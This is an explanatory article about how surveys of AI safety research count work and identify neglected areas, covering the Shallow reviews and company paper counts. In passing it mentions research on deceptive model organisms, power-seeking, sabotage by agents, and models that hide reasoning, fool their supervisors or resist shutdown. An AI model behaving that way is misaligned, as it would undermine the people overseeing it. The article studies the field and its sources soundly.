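# Surveys of AI safety research and the gaps they report

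## What a survey of AI safety research does and what counts as a gap

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents, or behavior their developers never intended (misalignment). Universities, AI companies, government institutes and charities publish this research as conference papers, preprints, company web pages and forum posts, or not at all, and no institution keeps a register of it. A field survey tries to list the work and sorts it into categories, called a taxonomy, so that readers can see how much attention each problem gets. A gap is an area with little or no work relative to some standard of how much it needs.

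Surveys differ on what counts as AI safety research. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) includes AI ethics and AI policy alongside technical work. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) counts only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, a definition taken from the risk policies of leading AI developers and the field's own research agendas. Silva and Oduro criticise this definition and apply it to show that it leaves out harm to Black communities. The choice of definition greatly affects how many papers count as safety research. Silva and Oduro screened 1,882 papers that *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) had classed as safety, and classed only 27 per cent of them that way. They classed most of the others as reliability research or general machine learning, largely because Roytburg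 and Miller's definition includes robustness and uncertainty estimation for ordinary models.

### Why people survey the field

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) count the safety papers of three large companies, partly to help governments and foundations avoid funding work that the companies are likely to do anyway. These funders might do better to back different approaches, so that the field has several lines of defence. Delaney, Guest and Williams also warn against choosing grants by the count alone, because a funder still has to consider how promising an approach is, whether it could do harm, and whether the institution in question is the right one to pursue it.

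Newcomers need to find out what people are working on. The forum author Larks posted *2016 AI risk literature review and charity comparison* to help donors choose between organisations, but one reader replied that it was just as useful for anyone who wanted an overview of two of the institutes' research papers. Established researchers can also be unsure which technical directions to pursue, and *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this uncertainty partly holds back progress.

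Governments want a list of research priorities that several of them can agree on. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) list the priorities that emerged from a May 2026 meeting in Singapore, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They intend the list to inform research funding, standards development and international coordination. They argue that although companies and countries compete over what AI can do, knowledge about managing its risks often helps every party and can be shared with little downside.

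The first surveys were yearly literature reviews written for donors. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, dates them to 2016, when Larks published the first one. Larks compared each organisation's research output with its budget, and a new edition followed every year up to 2021. Juric and colleagues introduced a different method in 2020. They retrieved records from publication databases on 26 January and counted papers from 1985 to 2019 to find trends and knowledge gaps. Annual reviews of research agendas appeared from 2023 to 2025. Delaney and colleagues published their company count in September 2024, and O'Brien and colleagues published their survey of expert opinion in May 2025. In December 2025, Roytburg and Miller used a corpus of 102,329 conference papers to study how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. The Singapore list appeared in July 2026. In November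 2026, Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify 69,290 conference papers. They count 34 safety papers at ten large conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, and this growth may explain why surveyors turned to automated methods.

### The research areas that recur

Delaney and colleagues drew up eleven categories from earlier research agendas and conversations with experts. Other taxonomies contain many of the same areas under different names. In training on human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and the model is then trained to give more answers of the kind they prefer. Much of the research is on how to keep this working when answers become too hard for a person to judge, for instance by having two AI systems criticise each other's reasoning before a human decides. Interpretability researchers try to translate the numbers inside a trained model into concepts a person can follow.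 Robustness researchers focus on the worst case, and try to keep a system's behaviour sound on strange or hostile inputs. Evaluations test whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as skill at cyber attacks, and help the developer decide whether to release the model or continue training it.

A model organism of misalignment is an AI model that researchers deliberately give a bad trait, such as a habit of deceiving its users, to check whether proposed safety methods work on it. The name comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice serve as model organisms. Multi-agent safety concerns risks that arise when several AI systems interact. For example, two pricing programs might settle on high prices although nobody instructed either of them to collude. Safety by design means building AI on principles that make its safety provable or easier to verify, instead of testing a trained system afterwards.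 Conceptual work clarifies or formalises notions that other safety research relies on, mostly without experiments on current models. It covers questions such as what it means for a system to have a goal, or what would make a system corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off.

These areas overlap. A study of a deceptive model organism may use interpretability tools throughout, but a surveyor who wants to count each paper only once has to assign it to one area. Delaney and colleagues chose the best fit for each paper, and Silva and Oduro gave each safety paper one primary category. Assigning each paper to one area can noticeably lower a small area's count.

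### Four ways to survey the field

The oldest method is reading by hand. A reviewer gathers a year's papers and posts, reads or skims them, and groups them into research agendas, which are lines of work that span several papers or groups and share methods, aims or leaders. This method has wide reach because a person who follows the field knows to look beyond peer-reviewed papers. Juric and colleagues observe that a considerable amount of interesting work never passes peer review and appears only in preprints, blog posts and the comments beneath them. A reviewer can also record that an agenda has strong critics or that everyone has stopped working on it. But a hand review doesn't provide a measurement of the field, since one agenda may occupy hundreds of engineers and another a single doctoral student, and a second reviewer would probably group the work differently. Hand reviews also lean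 towards legible work, meaning work that outsiders can find and classify, usually a paper on an already recognised problem.

A bibliometric survey counts publications by a stated rule. The surveyor picks databases or conferences and a time period, selects papers with search terms or a language model, sorts them into categories and counts them. Because the rule stays fixed, the surveyor can measure growth over time and each area's share of the papers, and other people can repeat the count.

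Most errors in a survey arise in selecting the papers. Juric and colleagues adjusted their search terms until about 90 per cent of the papers returned were relevant, a measure called precision, which they checked by sampling. The search's recall, the share of all relevant papers that it finds, could be far lower, and sampling the results cannot measure it because they don't include the papers the search missed. Juric and colleagues also found no usable search for some topics, such as verifiability, which is whether one can check that a system meets its specification. Verifiability is therefore absent from the areas they searched, but this doesn't show that research on it is lacking.

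Even a perfect search also misses research that was never written up. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons for companies to keep safety results to themselves: a result may also make AI systems more capable and so help a competitor, publishing a defence may help people who want to break it, and writing papers is tedious. They therefore separately assessed how strongly reputation, regulation and the usefulness of the product would push companies to work on each area. This is a sensible correction, though it relies on judging companies' motives rather than counting papers.

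Counting people and money can capture work that is never published. The surveyor goes through staff lists, grants and budgets, and converts part-time work into full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person working full time on an area. Of the four procedures, this one comes closest to measuring neglectedness, which is how few resources an area receives, regardless of its importance or the chance of progress in it. It doesn't measure what the effort produces. It also needs a definition of a safety researcher, which is hard to apply consistently inside a company. Delaney and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a safety technique and also makes AI systems respond more helpfully. An engineer who works on it could count as a safety researcher or as a product developer, and at a large company that choice may determine whether the area looks heavily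 or thinly staffed.

The remaining procedure compares existing work with a list of needs, which can come from a group of experts or a single theorist. For *Expert Survey*, a study by O'Brien and colleagues published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), 53 specialists rated parts of a list of 105 research areas on importance and on tractability, meaning how likely work in the area is to make progress. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* takes a list of core problems that the researcher davidad posted in August 2023 and matches research agendas to each problem. It matches 24 agendas to the problem that human values are fragile and hard to specify, and six to the problem that a system with a goal has reasons to resist shutdown or modification.

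This is the only procedure that can show that a problem receives too little work, because the others don't estimate how much is enough. The estimate is its weak part, though. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* presents its list of problems as noncanonical and as belonging to one view of the field, so a researcher who rejects that view has no reason to worry that few agendas address one of them. Even for someone who accepts the list, the difference between 24 agendas and six shows little, since six large agendas could contain more work than 24 small ones.

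### Three meanings of a gap

The word "gap" covers three findings that people often confuse. A category may be empty, meaning that the surveyor found no work to put under that heading of the taxonomy. An area may have a small share, meaning that it has some work but a low percentage of the total. Or an area of any size may have a shortfall, meaning that it has less work than the importance of the problem calls for. To see how much these findings can differ, consider a hypothetical field of 200 full-time researchers in which a panel has estimated how many people each area needs.

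| Area (invented figures) | Researchers now | Share of the field | Researchers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 120 | 60% | 200 |
| Robustness | 70 | 35% | 60 |
| A standard for labelling AI-made images | 10 | 5% | 8 |
| Safety of a type of computer that nobody has built | 0 | 0% | 0 |

If a gap means an empty category, the unbuilt computer counts as one, even though there is nothing to do there yet. If it means a share below 10 per cent, the labelling standard also counts, even though it already has two more people than it needs. Neither definition includes evaluations, which is the largest area in the table but is short of 80 people, more than the whole staff of robustness.

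The findings also depend on different decisions: the small share on how the surveyor groups topics, and the shortfall on how many people the panel thinks are needed. If the surveyor merges image labelling with robustness, the small share disappears, because the combined area has 40 per cent of the field. If the surveyor splits evaluations into twelve topics of ten people each, the table has twelve new small shares. Neither change affects what anyone works on. The shortfall in evaluations as a whole remains after both changes, but it disappears if the panel lowers its estimate of the need from 200 people to 110.

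If surveyors build their categories from the papers they find, no category will be empty, because each one starts with at least one paper. Delaney and colleagues could report two empty categories among the companies' papers because they had taken their categories from agendas and experts beyond those companies.

Silva and Oduro find that only 28 of 2,182 safety papers (1.3 per cent) cover control (methods for using AI systems safely even if they are misaligned), scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk. They conclude that the catastrophic risks behind the field's public case are almost absent from its peer-reviewed output. That is a fair reading of the main programmes of the ten conferences they studied. However, they left out workshops and the tracks for datasets and benchmarks, and a test for dangerous capabilities could well appear in one of those, or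 in a report published by a company or government institute. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much work exists on these risks or how much they require, so it isn't enough to establish a shortfall.

A real shortfall in protection may not call for more research. Casper and Mindermann describe the science on child sexual abuse material and AI-made sexual images of real people as comparatively mature. They see the main obstacles as standardisation, adoption, and safeguards that are too easy to remove. New methods could improve the safeguards, but more research would not persuade developers who have not adopted the existing tools to do so.

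## Reading the field by hand in annual reviews of research agendas

The annual reviews from 2023 to 2025 form one series, the "Shallow reviews", posted on the forum LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. Arb Research, a small research consultancy, produced the 2025 edition with funding from the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The reviewers call their work shallow because they aren't specialists in most of the topics and spent only about two hours on each entry in 2025 and about one in 2024. They want the reviews to help readers look up half-remembered work and help new researchers see their options and find the right people to ask.

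No 2026 edition seems to have appeared yet. An edition on the same schedule would cover the year to 30 November 2026. A member of the team told a reader that they were thinking of replacing the annual edition with a continuously updated one. The reviewers estimate that the field grows by about 20 per cent a year, and they expect that a handmade list this detailed will eventually stop making sense.

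### From 3,300 links to about 70 agendas

For this series, the reviewers define AI safety as technical work meant to keep future AI systems from causing large, unintended harm. They leave out policy, strategy, misuse, standards, legislation, AI rights and general tests of capability. They don't apply this rule strictly, since the 2025 edition includes two entries on misuse, one on testing models for knowledge of biological and chemical weapons and one on stopping people from retraining openly released models for harmful purposes. The reviewers use only public information, mostly papers and blog posts, so they miss the private documents and chat servers where researchers exchange unfinished work.

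*Methodology*, a page on the review's website, lists the sources the team searched for the year from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. They collected every paper on the preprint server arXiv with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all papers by about 120 AI safety researchers, every post on the Alignment Forum, and every LessWrong post about AI. They added the link collections of four people who follow the field, whatever they came across on Twitter during the year, and the pages of several conferences and workshops.

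Some academics write "steerability" where forum writers would say "alignment", so the team searched for both. The search for "alignment" also returned unrelated papers about indexing sequences, which the reviewers had to remove. A paper on a safety problem that used none of the three search phrases could still be included through the list of 120 researchers, but only if the team already knew its author.

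The team collected about 300 links by hand, then wrote software to gather more, for a total of about 3,300. A language model discarded links that looked irrelevant and assigned the rest to provisional agendas. This process had systematic omissions, so the team reviewed and reclassified the remaining links by hand. They had set the filter to keep doubtful cases, but this manual review couldn't recover any paper it had wrongly discarded.

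The reviewers give two figures for the number of links they included, about 700 and about 800. The larger may count listings and the smaller separate works, since many works appear under more than one agenda and the output counts printed on the entries add up to 826. The reviewers also give two figures for the number of links they first collected, 3,300 and more than 2,000, so they could have kept anywhere from a fifth to two fifths.

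They drafted the taxonomy from the previous year's list, their own knowledge and the first papers they had collected. They also tried to get a language model to revise it from the bottom up to fit the papers, but the results "weren't very good", and they don't explain what was wrong. Instead, team members divided the roughly 70 agendas among themselves and split or merged many of them. A workable automatic method would have let other people rerun the classification and compare the results.

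At two hours each, 70 entries take about 140 hours. The entry on sparse coding, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into interpretable parts, lists 44 works. Two hours allows less than three minutes for each work, even if the reviewer did nothing else. That is too little time to check a paper's results, so the entries are much better evidence of what people worked on than of whether it succeeded.

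The reviewers then asked ten friends in AI safety to review the draft, which ran to about 80 pages, and asked 50 technical researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best. They thank 34 people by name for various kinds of help, including Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, who lead agendas of their own. An agenda's leader is well placed to spot a missing paper or an outdated name, but is probably not the best judge of whether the entry needs a harsher critique. Still, a taxonomy by one person usually gets less checking than this. *technical ai safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, warns that it probably leans towards familiar research areas and asks readers for corrections.

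### Why the unit is the agenda

An agenda is a body of work with shared methods, aims or leaders, and a paper or person can belong to several. Some agendas are tightly organised, such as Anthropic's work on circuits, the components inside a model that carry out a particular computation. Others hardly have an identity. For example, most AI companies do "iterative alignment", the reviewers' name for nudging models towards better behaviour by optimising their outputs, but it has no leader.

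Grouping work by research agenda suits a newcomer. Someone who wants to build lie detectors for language models needs to know that people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute all work on them, and a list sorted by organisation would separate these projects. Larks's earlier reviews compared organisations, which suited donors because they fund organisations rather than agendas. The 2024 Shallow review still aimed to show funders how much money each line of work had received, though the reviewers admitted that this was hard. In 2025 they stopped collating public funding figures.

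Work on an agenda can also continue after the team that started it is gone, and then people may disagree about whether the agenda is still active. A reader of the 2024 edition was surprised to find OpenAI's Superalignment effort presented as continuing, since press reports had described the team as fully dissolved and its leaders had left. One of the reviewers replied that relevant work continued in OpenAI's alignment science group and elsewhere. The reader had seen no new work from OpenAI on the team's stated goal of building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. They may both have been right about the facts. The reviewers have no rule for how much continuing work makes an agenda active, so a count of active agendas depends on judgements like this.

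The reviewers wrote in 2024 that reviewing by agenda excludes exploratory work, or "anything which doesn't have a manifesto". They also had trouble classifying organisations that pursue many ideas at once, and listed them under "Miscellaneous". These included Apollo Research, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the safety institutes of two governments. The 2025 edition has no such heading. It gives five large AI companies their own section, "Labs", and lists most other organisations under the agendas they work on.

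The entry names also changed. Several in 2024 referred to a person or group, such as "Saxe lab" or "Krueger Lab Mila". The 2025 names mostly describe a kind of solution, such as "Data filtering" or "Model diffing", and the reviewers call the new agendas less "charisma-based". This makes it easier to find work on a topic by unfamiliar researchers, but it also makes the two editions harder to compare, because the work listed under one 2024 entry may be spread across several in 2025.

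### From control and understanding to black-box and white-box

The 2024 edition had one large heading for understanding existing models and another for controlling them. The 2025 edition instead divided work mainly into "black-box" and "white-box" safety, which moved much familiar work to different headings. Black-box methods work with a model's training, inputs and outputs without looking inside it, while white-box methods examine or change the numbers inside.

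| Line of work | Heading in 2024 | Heading in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Understand existing models | Evals |
| Reverse engineering of models | Understand existing models | White-box safety |
| Changing a model's internal activity as it runs | Control the thing | White-box safety |
| Iterative alignment | Control the thing | Black-box safety |
| AI with quantitative safety guarantees | Control the thing | Safety by construction |
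| Game theory among AI systems | Theory | Multi-agent first |

The reviewers say only that they made the change in response to shifts in the field. A footnote to the 2024 edition suggests a more specific reason: much interpretability research aims at interventions for alignment or control, so separating understanding from control divides people who use the same tools for the same purpose. The new division groups methods by the access they need to the model, which is usually easier to determine than the researcher's purpose.

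Some entries still fit their categories badly. The reviewers list "Inference-time: Steering" under black-box safety, although they define it partly as manipulating a model's internal representations. They list lie detectors under white-box safety, although some of these use only what the model writes. They concede that their white-box section "isn't very conceptually clean".

Anyone who uses the headings to look for trends could be badly misled, because agendas move between headings from one edition to the next. In 2024 "Safety by design" had one entry, an approach by the company Conjecture. The nearest heading in 2025, "Safety by construction", has three, but two of them have clear predecessors that the 2024 edition listed under "Control the thing": work on quantitative guarantees that an AI's outputs meet a formal safety specification, and work on reproducing the brain circuits behind human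 social instincts. The 2025 edition moved Conjecture's approach to a list of agendas without public output that year.

"Multi-agent first" has six entries, two of which are specifically about aligning several AI systems with one another. The others cover topics such as designing AI around civic rules and respecting the differing values of human communities. Part of this work appeared in 2024 under "Theory", in a subsection called "Understand cooperation" that included the Center on Long-Term Risk and FOCAL, a university laboratory for cooperative AI. The new heading makes the area easier to find, but readers can't infer from it that more people work there.

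### What an entry holds

The entry on chain-of-thought monitoring in *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* is typical of the review's fuller entries. Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The reviewers define the agenda as supervising this text to detect deception or other misalignment, rather than studying the model's internal states.

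The reviewers next give a theory of change, which explains how the work is supposed to reduce risk. In this case, the theory is that a model's written reasoning reveals what it is about to do, so a human or another AI can read it and catch a harmful plan before the model carries it out. The reviewers add that this works only if the text reflects the model's actual reasoning and continues to do so under training pressure that might make it obscure.

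The reviewers then classify the agenda with a scheme from the researcher Richard Ngo. They label the agenda's approach "engineering", meaning that people improve a system by iterating over its outputs. Other agendas study behaviour, study the algorithms inside a model, or supply concepts through mathematics and philosophy. They label its target case "average", meaning a world where alignment is fairly easy. A "worst-case" agenda is meant for a world where AI systems commonly seek power and hide messages in their text. The reviewers assume, among other things, that chains of thought are faithful in the easy world, so a reader can see from the label that monitoring is most likely to work where the danger is smallest.

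The classification also includes a guess at which of davidad's core problems the agenda would help with if it succeeded. The monitoring entry lists three, including the danger that a highly capable system could fool its human supervisors. It then lists 13 researchers and one research group, three funders (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), a rough staff estimate, four critiques and 17 outputs.

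*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Yanda Chen and colleagues, is listed both as an output of the agenda and as a critique of it. This is reasonable, because a study of when monitoring fails is also research on monitoring. But it means that a long list of outputs may include many results that count against an agenda. The reviewers don't summarise the papers' findings or judge whether the critiques succeed, so a reader has to open the papers to learn how serious the agenda's problems are.

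What counts as an output also varies. One of the six outputs listed for the learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, is an index page for forum posts. The outputs for capability evaluations include a foundation's call for grant proposals. Several entries list the same work twice. Comparing agendas by the length of these lists would therefore be unreliable even if every agenda published at the same rate.

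### Errors that readers found

The most serious complaint about the 2025 edition came from a commenter at AE Studio, a company whose agenda is to look for overlooked approaches to alignment. The commenter said that the company's entry listed all three of its outputs under titles that didn't exist, such as "Learning Representations of Alignment", although the links led to real work by the company. The entry also listed a critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", which the commenter couldn't find and whose web address contained the words "example-critique". The commenter suspected that a language model had invented this material and reviewers had missed it, and wondered how many other entries had the same problem.

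The AE Studio entry now lists three real papers and no critique. Its counterpart on the review's website, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, also has a real title. Another reader asked how much AI had helped write the post. The reviewers replied that they had written it entirely themselves and pointed to their account of how they used language models. According to that account, models extracted details such as titles from the collected links, handled some of the final formatting, and did one simple task at a time under close supervision.

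An extraction error could explain false titles on working links, but not easily a critique with a placeholder address, since there was no page to extract it from. The critique more likely came from a generated draft or template that nobody finished checking, though the reviewers haven't confirmed this.

Similar mistakes remain in entries other than AE Studio's. The review credits a paper on inoculation prompting (asking a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards) to Nevan Wichers in one entry and to Said Boulite in another, although the second entry, on synthetic data, lists Wichers among its researchers. Two more papers, one on sabotage by AI agents and one on automated auditing, are also credited to different first authors in different entries. These errors hardly affect the map of the field, since a paper with the wrong name still has a working link and appears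 under the right agenda. An invented critique does more harm, because the critiques are the only part of an entry where a newcomer can learn what might be wrong with an agenda.

Most complaints about the 2024 edition were about omissions and classification. The researcher behind the agenda on human social instincts pointed out that it had been in the 2023 edition but was now missing, and the reviewers put it back. Alex Altair, who works on the mathematical foundations of agency, sent several corrections to his entry. The reviewers had classed his agenda as aimed at the worst case, which he said was definitely wrong, and had listed it as helping with a problem he didn't think it addressed. They made both changes. His corrections suggest that the labels for target case and alignment problem are less reliable than the names and links, because reviewers who don't work on an agenda have to guess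 its labels.

Another reader objected to two of the critiques listed for the agenda on guaranteed safety. One was a comment by Nate Soares that, by his own description, only restated the plan. The reader had already reported this under the 2023 edition, so at least one known mistake survived into the next year. The reader also wanted to drop a critique by Adam Gleave because he gave no detailed reasons for his doubts. The reviewers kept it and recorded the objection in a footnote. This seems better, since a specialist's unexplained doubt is weak evidence, but newcomers can still learn from it that the agenda is contested.

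Readers' corrections work best for agendas whose researchers read LessWrong. Altair could fix his entry in the comments, but an academic who has never heard of the review is unlikely to notice being left out. The 2024 reviewers said their list was weakest on academic work. They searched preprints more systematically for 2025, which should have helped, but people who already follow the forums are still the most likely to report an omission.

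Comments from readers help even less with work that hasn't taken a recognisable form. The reviewers say they try to include early and hard-to-classify research but generally fail, and "mostly capture legible work on legible problems". They also warn that leaving out a paper or a researcher is not strong evidence against its relevance. The work of active groups can also be missed. For example, the reviewers list Coordinal Research and Workshop Labs among the organisations that were active in 2025 but had no public safety output they knew of.

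## Counting the safety papers that AI companies publish

The Shallow reviews show which agendas a company works on, but not how much of its safety research goes to each topic. Delaney and colleagues tried to measure this for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by counting the safety papers these companies published from January 2022 to July 2024. Their figures are more than two years old and the field changes quickly, but they are still worth studying because the researchers released their data, publicly corrected a serious mistake and answered readers who had found other omissions.

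### How Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers

The researchers chose the three companies because these are arguably the leading developers of advanced AI. They left out Meta, Microsoft and most of Google, including the research group Google Brain before it merged with DeepMind in April 2023.

To be counted, a paper had to appear on a company's website or have a first author who listed one of the companies as an affiliation. It also had to help develop AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks of misuse or accident. This second requirement excluded research on correcting systems after their release, protecting models from theft, and removing personal data from models.

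The team read through the posts on the three websites. They also wrote a program to search arXiv for papers with certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies, and they checked the results by hand. They assigned each paper to a category based on its title and abstract, then used a language model to check their choices and sometimes changed them.

The first-author rule is simple to apply and prevents double counting. But if a doctoral student is the first author of a paper with nine DeepMind researchers, the paper doesn't count unless DeepMind's website links to it. The title search also favours people who describe their work as safety research, and can easily miss a paper that solves the same problem under a plainer title.

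Three of the eleven categories need explaining. A system has power-seeking tendencies if it tends to gather money, resources or influence because these help with almost any goal. Honest AI is research on getting systems to report accurately what they believe and how they reason. Unlearning removes dangerous knowledge, such as how to design a biological weapon, from a trained model.

| Area | Papers | Share | Forecast made in 2024 for company research |
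|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | No large fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | No large fall |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | No large fall |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Some increase |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Some increase |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Likely to stay slow |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | Some increase |
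| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Likely to stay slow |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Likely to stay slow |
| Control of untrusted AI systems | 0 | 0% | Some increase |

The four largest areas have 69 of the 80 papers, and the other seven have 11 in total. Multi-agent safety has none, partly because the search missed related work by DeepMind.

The largest category is also very broad. It includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies already use in their products, and debate between AI systems, which is still speculative. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to concentrate on methods that bring quick benefits. So a funder interested in debate can't conclude from the 31 papers that companies are researching it enough.

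### The correction from 61 papers to 80

Delaney and colleagues first published a version with only 61 papers, which fell into eight of the eleven categories. A fault in the code had excluded relevant papers from the arXiv search, so this version lacked almost a quarter of the final set. The team finalised the corrected report on 25 September 2024, described the fault on GitHub, and left the original version online.

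The corrected report doesn't list the changes by category, but some can be inferred. One category that was empty now has papers. It was most likely model organisms, which has one, but it could also have been unlearning or safety by design, which have two each. In the interpretability section, the text still attributes 12 of the "17 papers" to Anthropic, while the heading gives 19. If 17 is left over from the first version, only two of the 19 papers added in the correction were about interpretability.

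The main conclusion didn't change. Both versions named model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design as the areas where progress may be slow without support from governments, charities or universities. This is mildly reassuring, but the conclusion was never very sensitive to the count. It only requires that an area has few or no papers and that companies have little reason to work on it. An area with two papers still meets the first condition, and the code fault didn't affect the second.

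### What the corrected search still missed

After Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, shared the report on LessWrong, Arthur Conmy of DeepMind's interpretability team estimated that its data missed about half of the company's work on mechanistic interpretability in the period. He listed three missing papers and two more that would count under a broad definition. He thought a broad definition was only fair, because the human-feedback category seemed to include almost any paper on refining a trained model that mentioned aligning it.

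Oscar Delaney replied that most of these papers had no search term in the title and no link on DeepMind's website. He declined to add them because making exceptions for one company would be inconsistent with how the team had treated the others. That is a reasonable way to keep to a stated rule, but it leaves the papers out of the count. Adding all five would raise interpretability from 24 to 28 per cent of the total. Nobody in the discussion checked the other categories in a similar way, and they may be just as incomplete.

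Companies also differ in what they call a paper. Anthropic's website listed its "Circuits Updates", a series of short research notes, as papers, so Delaney and colleagues counted them. Conmy pointed out that DeepMind's team had published blog posts of a comparable standard, which weren't counted. Delaney preferred to accept each company's own label rather than decide for himself what qualified as a paper. Relying on these labels probably exaggerates Anthropic's lead in interpretability.

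The counts for the smallest categories depend on very few labelling decisions. The language model had put a paper on how to discover agents under interpretability, and the team moved it to safety by design. It is one of only two papers in that category, where the team said progress was likely to stay slow.

### Can incentives stand in for unseen research?

Research that companies never publish is a larger problem, because it affects the counts for some areas more than others. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability research fairly harmless to publish, but think companies are especially likely to hold back robustness research. Companies may therefore do more robustness research, relative to interpretability, than their ten robustness papers and 19 interpretability papers suggest.

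Their assessment of reputation, regulation and usefulness is meant to allow for this. They left out the values of employees and leaders because it was unclear how a general wish to reduce AI risks would affect the choice of topic.

Work on human feedback scores well on all three. It makes a chatbot less likely to offend people or to produce prohibited content such as hate speech, and much more helpful to its users. The areas they expected to stay slow offer companies far less:

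- **Model organisms of misalignment** have little to offer customers, and news of a deliberately deceptive model could alarm the public. The results might also encourage regulation, or help to show in court that a company knew its product could be dangerous.
- **Multi-agent safety** suffers from unclear blame. If several companies' systems cause harm together, it's hard to hold any one developer responsible, so reputation and regulation put less pressure on each of them.
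- **Safety by design** takes a long time to pay off. It could also require companies to abandon deep learning, the technique behind today's advanced systems, without a well-researched alternative.

Topics that the companies publish little about may still be studied elsewhere. The report mentions, for example, that a British government agency had committed £59 million for work on formal safety guarantees, one approach to safety by design.

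The incentives analysis helps most in judging which low paper counts indicate that companies do little research. More truthful AI systems would be valuable products, so companies have reason to work on honesty and to keep the results from competitors. The three published papers on honesty are therefore weak evidence that little work exists. Safety by design has no obvious commercial use in the near future, so a company would gain less by hiding its work. The two papers in that area are therefore better evidence that companies do little.

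The analysis of corporate incentives is a much less reliable guide to what a particular company will do. Anthropic produced most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may explain this better than general corporate incentives. Anthropic researchers also pioneered model organisms, even though the analysis identifies several reasons for a company to avoid them. These are large exceptions because the study covers only three companies.

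The same incentive can also either discourage or encourage research. A company might avoid interpretability because better tools could lead governments to demand explanations of AI decisions. But if such rules are coming anyway, the company has a reason to get ahead of its competitors in interpretability. One of Stein-Perlman's readers raised a similar point about model organisms. If researchers found it difficult to produce dangerous traits, their results would weaken the case for regulation. So a company's attitude toward this research may depend on what it expects the experiments to show.

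That reader also asked why control wasn't among the areas likely to stay slow, since it had no papers and the analysis found few incentives for it. The report explains that nothing in control seemed to conflict with a company's interests, and it predicts that companies will adopt control if outsiders show that it works. But it also suggests that companies might dislike the publicity of assuming that their own models could be misaligned. This seems close to the reputational worry it raises about model organisms, so its different forecasts for the two areas look rather subjective.

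Strong incentives don't guarantee good research. Companies have good reason to develop safety evaluations, but they also have a reason to make them easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues recommend outside funding for evaluations regardless of how much work the companies do on them. The incentives analysis doesn't estimate how many people work on each area. Only information from inside the companies would show whether anyone is working on an area with no published papers.

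### Research before and after deployment

Delaney and colleagues looked only at research on developing safe systems, so their count can't show whether companies neglect problems that appear once people use those systems. Strauss, Moure and colleagues covered both development and use in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), and compared companies with universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) from January 2020 to March 2025. They classed 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research, 795 from universities and 383 from companies.

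The companies are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities are Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Strauss and colleagues count technical and policy research that identifies or reduces harm from AI, or makes models safer or more reliable, at any point in a product's life. Their definition is far broader than the one in the 2024 report and includes work on bias, privacy and corporate disclosure.

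Most of their papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. It had no papers from Anthropic, so they added material from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, including the data that Delaney and colleagues had gathered on those two companies. The two studies are therefore not fully independent, and any omission in Delaney and colleagues' data could carry over into the second study.

Strauss and colleagues first kept papers whose title or abstract contained words such as "safety", "bias" or "evaluation". A language model then rejected about two thirds of these and assigned each of the rest to one of eight categories. Strauss and colleagues call the model o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini in different places, which makes the classification hard to repeat exactly.

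Credit for each paper was also divided equally among its authors, so if two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI receives half a paper. This is fairer to collaborations than the first-author rule. Dividing the credit reduces the totals to 1,527 generative AI papers for the companies and 3,578 for the universities. About one in six of the company papers concerns safety and reliability, compared with one in eight of the university papers.

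Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing and evaluation, mostly before deployment. Universities now do most of the work on ethics and bias. Neither companies nor universities do much research on the effects of products in everyday use, which the researchers blame on commercial pressure and a preoccupation with catastrophic risks.

This division depends partly on their categories. They define alignment as pre-deployment work and include deception in it, although a model can also deceive people after release. They acknowledge that several papers on persuasion and on sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing too readily with its user, ended up under alignment or elsewhere. They asked two language models what share of the testing and evaluation papers dealt substantively with deployed systems, and got estimates of 15 to 35 per cent.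 Both models left many papers unclassified, so the range is rough.

To rely less on the categories, Strauss and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for words linked to eight risky topics or settings. Only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers matched. The rates in the last two columns below are calculated from their totals.

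| Topic or setting | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
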